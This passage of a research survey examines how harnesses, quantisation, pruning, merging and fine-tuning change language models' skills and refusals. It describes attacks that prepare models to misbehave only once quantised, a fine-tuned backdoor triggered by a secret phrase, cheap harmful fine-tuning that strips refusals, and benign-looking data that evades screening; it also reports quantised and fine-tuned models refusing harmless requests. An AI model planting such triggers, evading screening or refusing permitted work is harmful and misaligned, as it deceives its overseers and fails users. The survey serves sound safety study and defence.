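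Much clearer evidence came in 2026 from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores it by how few actions it needs compared with people. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, or "harnesses", which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense a long history into a summary. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which governs how much the model thinks before it acts.

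| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Thinking time greatly affected performance in the standard harness, though the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, thinking time hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapted harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. The effect of one alteration can therefore depend almost entirely on another, so testing thinking time in only one harness would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

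In the standard harness, the whole test cost nearly $50,000 with no thinking, compared with about $26,000 at maximum thinking effort.

OpenAI had identified the problem about five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this model scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official harness. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score to 38.3 percent with about a sixth of the output.

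Companies and benchmark designers both have reasonable arguments about which score is the right one. OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings it uses to train and sell its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

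The gap persists in GPT-6.2, a later version of the model that made it well known. ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this was GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter, and that it scored 70.3 percent in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap, with 97.5 percent against 49.8 in the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, claims a still larger effect. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares a score of 99.95 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the company's own software, with an official 30.16 percent. The value of that comparison depends on how closely the two sets of games match, and the company is advertising its product.

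The score also depends on the model. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features and still reached only 38.3 percent. In the standard harness, the official score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a larger gain than Astra got from its adapter. But moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added less than 8 points in the standard harness, far less than changing the harness did for either model.

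Memory mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, which makes it a form of elicitation, but tools can let a model do things it could not do by thinking alone. A program that searches thousands of routes is one example, even if the model wrote the program. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

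A better scaffold seems to usually bring a substantial gain on long tasks in which the model must learn as it goes. There is less reason to expect a gain on tests made up of separate short questions, where the model has nothing to remember. Scaffolds that worked are probably also overrepresented in published results.

### Does any of this alter the model?

Sun and colleagues do not count a new prompt, temperature or scaffold as a change to the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, and they also exclude steering. This distinction is practical because if every new system prompt made a new model, businesses would create thousands of new models a day, each perhaps with its own legal duties. Also, when someone copies a model, they copy its weights. A copy of a fine-tuned model therefore keeps the behaviour it gained from fine-tuning, whereas a copy of Grok's weights would not have included the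 lines that xAI blamed.

The argument against a rule based only on the weights is that people use a complete product, and its risks and performance can change more with the harness than with further training. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, training on harmful data lowered ability scores by only 1.4 points on average, while a new harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at the same reasoning effort. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but such a rule would cover the training and not the new harness, even though the harness produced the larger change.

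Steering is an especially hard case for the usual definition, which counts a model as changed only if its weights change. Arditi and colleagues showed that the subtraction described above can also be built permanently into the weights, with the same effect on the model's answers. Only this second version changes the model under that definition, although no user could tell the two apart.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a chatbot's memory of its user may count as adapting the AI system, if not the model, and they leave open how far system-level parts should enter the assessment. Their distinction works well enough for deciding whether there is a new model to register, but it is a poor guide to whether an old safety test still applies. A developer who tests a model in a harness that discards its reasoning may find that it fails at some long and dangerous task, and the same weights may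 succeed in a harness that somebody else releases a month later.

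## What happens when weights are edited without further training?

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines the weights of several models. All three apply arithmetic directly to the stored weights and take far less computing power than training.

### How rounding works

A weight stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 different values, and a weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16. The software therefore splits the weights into small groups, often of 128, and places 16 evenly spaced levels between the smallest weight in the group and the largest. For b bits, the gap between levels is

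s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* Suppose a group contains just four weights: −0.30, −0.11, 0.02 and 0.45. The gap is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05, so the levels are −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and so on up to 0.45.

| Original weight | Number stored in the file | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.11 | 4 | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 |
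| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 |

The file also stores the gap and starting point for each group, so it shrinks to slightly more than a quarter of its original size. No weight changes by more than half the gap, which is 0.025 here. The gap would be about 0.003 with 8 bits and about 0.11 with 3 bits.

A single very large weight can spoil the rounding for its whole group. If the 0.45 were 4.20, the gap would be 0.30, and both −0.11 and 0.02 would become zero. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors would do the most harm, then try to keep those small.

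### Effects on skill

Liu and colleagues quantised reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and tested them on maths, science and programming. With the best method at each setting, quantising to 8 bits lowered scores by less than one point on average, even when they also rounded the activations. In four models based on Qwen, 4-bit weights lowered scores by at most 1.6 points with the better of two methods. At 3 bits, the loss was about 3 points for the two largest models and 11 for the smallest.

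Losses on hard problems are larger than the averages suggest. When Liu and colleagues cut both the weights and the activations of a 32-billion-weight model to 4 bits, it lost nothing on school-level maths but 4.2 points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. That is only five problems out of 120, but other researchers found the same pattern. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), low-bit models lost an average of 7 percent on the school-level problems and often failed AIME completely. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate more in longer solutions.

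Some studies report worse results at 4 bits. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such large losses on law-school admission questions, AIME and graduate-level science that the researchers continued with only 8 bits. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found that most methods noticeably reduced performance in two models of 7 to 8 billion weights.

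Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of model and method, since the number of bits alone doesn't reliably predict how much performance drops. In *CodeQuant2* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 52 percent on the 2025 AIME with one method and 61 percent with another, though both used 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

Below 3 bits per weight, the best results usually come from training the model to tolerate the rounding. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares several versions of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model. One with up to 2.6 bits per weight and extra training on reasoning scored 47 percent on AIME. A version whose weights take only three values scored 24 percent, and one with about 1 bit per weight scored 13 percent, though it solved 78 percent of school-level maths problems.

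Some developers now include rounding in their own post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the weights of the model's "experts", sections of the network that each handle only some of the tokens, to 4 bits. The original model therefore already works partly at 4 bits, and users lose no accuracy by running those weights at that precision.

Quantisation can be worthwhile even when it reduces a model's performance. Liu and colleagues found that 32-billion-weight models at 3 bits scored about 17 points higher on programming than a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, with files of about the same size.

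### The same score with different answers

In 2024, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* compared six ways of quantising Llama 2 and Yi chat models on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong.

The flips nearly cancelled out because models tend to be less certain of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. On a test of general knowledge, one 4-bit method changed 5 percent of the largest Llama 2 model's right answers and 13 percent of its wrong ones. At these rates, a model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 changes three right answers and about five wrong ones. Roughly a third of the changed wrong answers become correct by chance, so the model loses three points and gains about two.

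Users might notice the effect of quantisation in longer answers. When GPT-4 graded conversations out of ten, the largest Llama 2 model scored 7.4 before quantisation and between 6.8 and 7.2 afterwards. Some smaller models scored higher after quantisation than before, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading.

Even rounding a model's weights to 8 bits can seriously harm its performance if the method is unsuitable. One method that also rounded the activations changed 36 percent of the answers that Yi-34B had got right, but only 3 percent of those that the largest Llama 2 model had got right.

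### Refusals after rounding

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Most of the quantised versions were in GGUF, a family of file formats popular for running models on personal computers, and the rest used AWQ or GPTQ. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
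|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6 bits | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5 bits | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 |

In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved, but refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on the study's direct measure. Someone who checked only answer quality would probably have approved these versions. Refusals fell by 62 and 68 points for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 21 and 23 for one with 3 billion, and 12 and 16 for Mistral-7B. The drop may be even smaller in much larger models, but Kadadekar did not test any.

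The largest losses are hard to interpret. The small Llama model's quality score rose by 8 points, and rounding alone would not normally improve a model's writing. GGUF files also usually run in different software from AWQ and GPTQ files, which may explain part of the gap between them. Kadadekar looked for a cause inside the models but found none, and the internal direction linked to refusal had hardly moved in any version.

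Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. In earlier research summarised in *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression sometimes weakened refusals and sometimes strengthened them, and moderate 4-bit quantisation could preserve or improve a model's trustworthiness.

### Models prepared to misbehave once quantised

An attacker can also cause such changes in behaviour deliberately. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once a user quantises it. After quantisation, their models wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker, or refused harmless requests. The attack works because many different sets of weights round to the same values, so the quantised model need not behave like the original.

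The first attacks worked only on fairly simple quantisation methods. *Widening the Gap* extended them to AWQ, GPTQ and some GGUF formats, which many more people use. Both papers describe experiments by researchers, but anyone can upload a model to a public site, and people who download and quantise it may not know that they are triggering an attack.

Testing only the original is therefore not enough. A site that scans uploaded models at full precision could pass one that becomes harmful on users' computers. The test has to cover the quantised version that people will actually run, and a new test is needed if they switch to another format. (Quantisation can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove, as a later section explains.)

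### Deleting weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest method removes the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large input. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. The method needs no retraining.

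*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier research in which 30 to 50 percent of a model's weights could be removed without retraining, but performance collapsed quickly beyond that. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that when a Llama 2 model was pruned with Wanda, its accuracy barely moved while the number of flips (answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse) rose steadily.

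Pruning may also spare specialised information. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed up to 60 percent of the weights from three small models, then looked for "features", patterns in the activations that tend to correspond to particular kinds of content. Rare features survived much better than common ones.

Deleting one particular weight can ruin a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing certain single weights made a model's perplexity about a thousand times higher and reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. Llama-7B has one such "super weight", according to a summary by Apple, where the researchers worked. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

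The super weight is in an early layer and produces a huge activation that persists through the rest of the network. This activation normally lowers the probability of very common words, such as "the". Without it, those words become far more likely and the model's text stops making sense.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment by deleting the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. OLMo-1B's score on school science questions fell from 61 percent to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's score fell only from 73 percent to 61 percent, although its perplexity rose 4,400-fold. A model that can no longer write properly may still be able to pick the most likely of four answers.

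In five other models, deleting the largest weights had no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the super-weight effect is not universal. That conclusion may be too strong, because Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in the activations and report that size alone is a poor guide. The other models may therefore have super weights that a search by size missed. Newer models built from many experts may have a similar weakness, since *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal.

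The share of weights deleted is therefore a poor measure of the effect, since removing a single weight from a model with 7 billion can do more damage than removing 2 billion others. Yu and colleagues also found that, in quantisation, simple rounding could compete with much more elaborate methods if it preserved the super weight and the activation it produces.

### Averaging models

Merging combines models that have the same architecture, usually ones fine-tuned from the same original. The simplest way is to average each weight. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the original, 0.26 in a version trained on maths and 0.18 in a version trained on law. The average of the two trained versions is 0.22. Averaging two models keeps half of each change. Another method adds both changes in full (+0.06 and −0.02) to the original, which gives 0.24. Researchers call the set of weight changes from one fine-tuning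 run a task vector.

Merging weights can improve a model or repair it. Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model improved accuracy. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced the damage fine-tuning did to safety while improving performance on the new task.

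In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging one misaligned model with well-behaved ones can make the result unsafe. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that the arithmetic that adds safety training to a model can also remove it.

A merge can affect a model's skills and safety differently. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two chat models with its own pretrained version, in varying proportions. Scores on a test of toxic text fell towards those of the pretrained models, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The researchers argue that such a merge must be at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. Their results are consistent with that, but averaging two sets of weights does not guarantee that the merged model's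 behaviour will fall between those of the two original models.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful medical requests were and another to refuse harmful requests, then merged the two in four ways. The merged models refused 81 to 85 percent of the harmful requests, nearly as many as the copy trained to refuse. But they graded at most 13 percent of the medical requests correctly, compared with 77 percent for the copy trained to grade and 25 percent for random guessing. The merged models also refused more harmless requests than the original model did.

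This is probably because the refusal training had used about 29 times as much data and changed the weights four to five times as much, so its changes dominated the merge. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both copies the same amount of data, one merging method kept more of the grading skill (20 percent correct) but refused only 29 percent of the harmful requests. The other three methods still graded no more than 10.5 percent correctly, so the size of the changes cannot be the whole explanation. These results come from one pair of skills in one model with a billion weights.

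### Ratings

| Edit | Capability | Propensity | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 bits | Rare | Probably rare | Rare |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | Conditional on method, model and difficulty of the task | Probably conditional | Conditional on method and model |
| Quantisation to 3 bits or fewer | Usual, especially on hard tasks | Probably conditional | Conditional on method and model |
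| Pruning up to about half the weights | Conditional on which weights go | Probably conditional | Probably conditional |
| Pruning well beyond half | Usual | Probably usual | Probably usual |
| Merging | Conditional on the models and the method | Conditional on the models | Conditional on the models and the method |

These ratings are for ordinary edits. A model that someone has prepared to misbehave after quantisation could change greatly even at a normally safe setting. The propensity ratings for quantisation and pruning are the least certain, because researchers who compress models mostly test skills and, less often, refusals. The refusal ratings for pruning are based more on the general loss of function than on direct tests.

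## How little training does it take to change what a model refuses?

Rounding or merging a model's weights sometimes weakens its refusals by accident, but further training weakens them much more reliably. In several experiments, ten harmful examples were enough. Harmless training data can also weaken refusals, though the size of the effect varies greatly with the model and the data.

### Ten harmful examples

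Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They gave each model 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the most harmful grade before and after fine-tuning.

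| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each training set came with its own system prompt.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples to make a model safe. The test requests did not overlap with the training data, so the models had become more willing to answer harmful requests in general. Training on ordinary instructions weakened refusals less, and the effect varied by type of request, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected.

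Larger models of the period were no sturdier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that such amounts are too small to reach any threshold for a "significant modification". (Legal thresholds come later.)

Newer models also refuse less after training on harmful examples. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples, after which it refused less than a third of harmful requests. In *Safety Offset Learning*, three Llama and Qwen models trained on harmful data had average harm scores of 4.59 to 4.74 out of 5 on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Such training therefore usually reduces refusals substantially, at least in the fairly small models that researchers have mostly tested.

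### Harmless examples

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four newer models on ordinary data from up to five fields. It measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less often than their originals.

| Change in refusal rate (points) | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
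| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusal rates fell by more than 15 percentage points in 11 of the 16 models. Training on maths did little to lower any model's rate, while training on code cut one model's rate from 78 to 14 percent and left another's nearly unchanged. Each figure comes from a single training run. A change of format may explain some of the drop, since a model that has learned to reply in code may no longer produce a recognisable refusal.

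Results often differed between benchmarks. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 percent of the harmful requests in one and 22.1 percent in another. General tests can also miss the failure that matters most to a particular user. Seth and colleagues trained a lending assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals on a general safety test fell by only 4 points. But on prompts that tested fair lending, the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67 to 96 percent. The original model had refused only 8 percent of those prompts, and the trained one refused none.

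*Safety Offset Learning* seems to contradict these results. It trained two of the same Llama models and another Qwen model on ordinary instructions, and average harm scores on AdvBench stayed between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal. It then used harmless requests that the model was inclined to refuse, paired with normal helpful answers. The scores rose to between 2.08 and 2.82, although an automatic check for harmful content flagged none of these examples.

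The proposed explanation is that both kinds of training teach the model to answer where it would have refused. With harmful data it learns this on harmful requests, and with the special harmless data it learns it on innocent ones, but the habit can spread from one to the other. Two conditions have to hold together:

- The model must have been quite likely to refuse the training requests. In four otherwise matched training sets, the original model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the requests, and harm scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03.
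- The requests must have no superficial feature that the model can learn to ignore. In one comparison, the original model refused over 90 percent of the requests in two training sets. One set had such a feature, and the model trained on it failed to refuse 5 percent of AdvBench requests. The other did not, and the figure was 69 percent.

Most harmless data fails the first condition, because models seldom refuse ordinary questions. The effect was also milder than that of training on harmful data. In one test, the trained model used no refusal phrase in 94 percent of its answers to harmful requests, but the average harm score was only 2.47, so many of those answers cannot have been very harmful.

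This account does not explain why a model would lose 64.5 points after training on ordinary code, which it had no reason to refuse. Differences in data and measurement probably explain part of the conflict between the two studies. A vague, useless answer lowers a refusal rate as much as a dangerous one, but it hardly raises a harm score. Ordinary training may also weaken refusals in some other way. For now, a substantial loss after harmless training is best rated as conditional on the model and the data.

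### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the same requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell to 2 percent. A pretrained model already continues a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening.

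A little arithmetic shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the two probabilities on the right are 0.8 and 0.9 before safety training, so their product is 0.72. If safety training cuts the first to 0.01 and leaves the second alone, the product falls to 0.009 and the model looks safe. Later training that restores only the first probability, that of the opening, brings the product back to 0.72.

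The usual training methods contribute to this weakness. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the examples don't teach the model to recover from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The model's probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of an answer. The learning signal at the start of an answer may also help explain why training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

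Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. The same researchers trained the model on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When the first five tokens were already harmful, the model went on to give a harmful answer 42 percent of the time before this training and 3 percent afterwards, with little loss of usefulness. It also lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in a better order roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens in three models, with much of the gain coming well after the start of the answer.

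The model may detect harm even when it doesn't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a signal of harmfulness in the activations that became clearer as a harmful answer went on. The signal was faint at the answer's own tokens but strong when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens a new reply. This suggests that the problem is more a weak link between detecting harm and acting on it than a failure to detect it.

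### A small target inside the network

Arditi and colleagues also found in steering experiments that removing a single direction from the activations was enough to suppress most refusals. If refusal depends on such a small part of the network's computation, training for an unrelated purpose could easily disturb it.

Asif and Amiri tested three ways this might happen. They allowed for several refusal directions at once and tracked them while training Llama-3.1-8B on the ten harmful examples.

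- *Drift*: harmful requests stop producing activations that point along the refusal directions.
- *Distortion*: the refusal directions themselves rotate. For a single direction that turns by an angle θ, the measure is 1 − |cos θ|, so a turn of 60 degrees scores 0.5.
- *Interference*: the training pushes activations along the refusal directions instead of leaving them alone. The measure is the length of the part of the push that lies along those directions, divided by the length of the whole push.

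As an example of the last measure, interference, suppose that training moves an activation by (3, 4) and that refusal lies along the second coordinate. The whole movement has length 5 and the part along refusal has length 4, so interference is 4/5, or 0.8. Real activations have thousands of coordinates. With four refusal directions in 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction would score only about 0.03, so a high score is unlikely to be due to chance.

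All three effects grew together during training, so the measurements alone cannot show which one reduced refusals. The evidence is strongest for interference, because penalizing changes along the refusal directions, as described earlier, preserved nearly all refusals.

Researchers still disagree about how separate these directions are from the rest of the network. Seth and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that changes to safety and capability cannot be cleanly separated. Asif and Amiri's protected model had a lower maths score, which fits that finding. The explanation based on opening words and the one based on directions may also describe the same weakness, if the refusal directions make the model begin with "I cannot".

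### Fine-tuning that adds refusals

Fine-tuning doesn't always make public models less safe. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used 15 benchmarks to compare models from Hugging Face with the chat models they derive from. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model. Two of them account for about four-fifths of the total loss, and one of these is Meta's pretrained version, from before the chat training. Another, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6 points higher than the chat model on safety and 12 points higher on tests of cyber misuse.

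Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B refused harmless requests more often, although their average safety score did not fall. A test made up only of harmful requests would have missed this change, or even scored it as an improvement.

These averages are weak evidence of how often public models change, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The safety score is also a crude measure of refusal. One of the Llama versions lost only 1.9 points even though its maker had set out to remove its refusals.

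### Removing political censorship from DeepSeek-R1

Retraining can remove refusals that have nothing to do with safety. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoided subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a retrained version that answers questions about them. Perplexity said it aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping the model's reasoning ability.

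Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 topics that experts had identified as censored, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 1,000 test prompts, the share of censored answers fell from about 85 percent to zero. Perplexity used 4,000 times as many examples as the smallest harmful experiments, but it wanted the model to give accurate and well-reasoned answers, not only to stop refusing.

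The model seems to have kept its abilities. Its scores on three general tests changed by a few tenths of a percent, and on the 2024 AIME it scored 79.8 percent, compared with 80.96 for the original. The difference is about a third of one problem on a 30-problem test. All these figures come from Perplexity. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose the sources of its training answers.

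The censorship figures depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as censorship. Perplexity found that the related model DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73 percent of sensitive questions. *R1dacted* (2025) found that V3 censored about 13 percent of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, also found refusals that Perplexity's test had missed. The model answered freely at full precision, but a copy with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which Perplexity ran in its own paid service, refused to discuss ten groups of topics. This case is an exception, because rounding to 8 bits rarely changes refusals much. The refusals suggest that the retraining had covered up the old behaviour without fully removing it.

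### Protecting refusals during training

The simplest defence is to mix refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. With the harmless Alpaca data, 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and 1,000 did no better. None of the mixtures restored the original model's safety.

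Protecting the opening of each answer worked better in the 2024 experiments. Qi and colleagues modified the training to tightly limit changes to the model's probabilities for the first five tokens, with much looser limits on later tokens.

| Llama 2 chat model | Original | Normal training | Protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
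| Harmful answers after training on summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Score for summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Score for school maths | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The model still learned its new tasks, though it learned less maths. Newer attacks can defeat this kind of protection. *Safety Offset Learning* cites a 2026 method that gets past defences that act only on the first tokens.

Both defences require control of the training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can impose them, but nobody can impose them on a person who has downloaded the weights. Some researchers have therefore tried to build resistance into the weights themselves. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) counts only two published methods with public models that offer any resistance to harmful fine-tuning, and says that harmful fine-tuning can also defeat the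 newer ones. (Resistance to relearning removed knowledge is a separate problem, which comes later.)

### Screening by companies that offer fine-tuning

A company that trains models for customers can also inspect their data first. The only measurements of how well this works date from 2023, and the results were poor. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17 percent of the requests and 21 percent of the answers. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data stopped none of the examples. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible, and companies have had three years since to improve theirs.

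Even a perfect detector of harmful content would miss harmless training data that weakens a model's refusals. In 2023, ten examples with no explicitly harmful content passed every filter the researchers tried, including GPT-4, but training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers from 0 to 87 percent. The harmless examples in *Safety Offset Learning* also passed that paper's content check.

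The company can instead test the finished model, which would catch most accidental losses, but a deliberate attacker may still hide the change. Qi and colleagues trained one model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave very harmful answers to 4 percent of the test requests without the phrase and 63 percent with it.

The weaknesses of screening matter to the debate over publishing model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models misses the main problem, because customers can fine-tune many closed models too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* replies that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public, and that nobody can reverse it. The second argument seems stronger for deliberate misuse, because a company can improve its filters or close a customer's account but cannot recall a downloaded file. The *International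 AI Safety Report 2026* also finds safeguards much easier to remove from open models, but adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do it.

### Repairs after training

Someone who accidentally weakens a model's refusals can often restore many of them. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations, which cut its refusal rate on one benchmark from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. Partly merging its weights with those of a safer model took about four seconds and raised the rate to 72.0 percent. The repaired model scored 53.1 percent on medical exam questions, slightly above the original.

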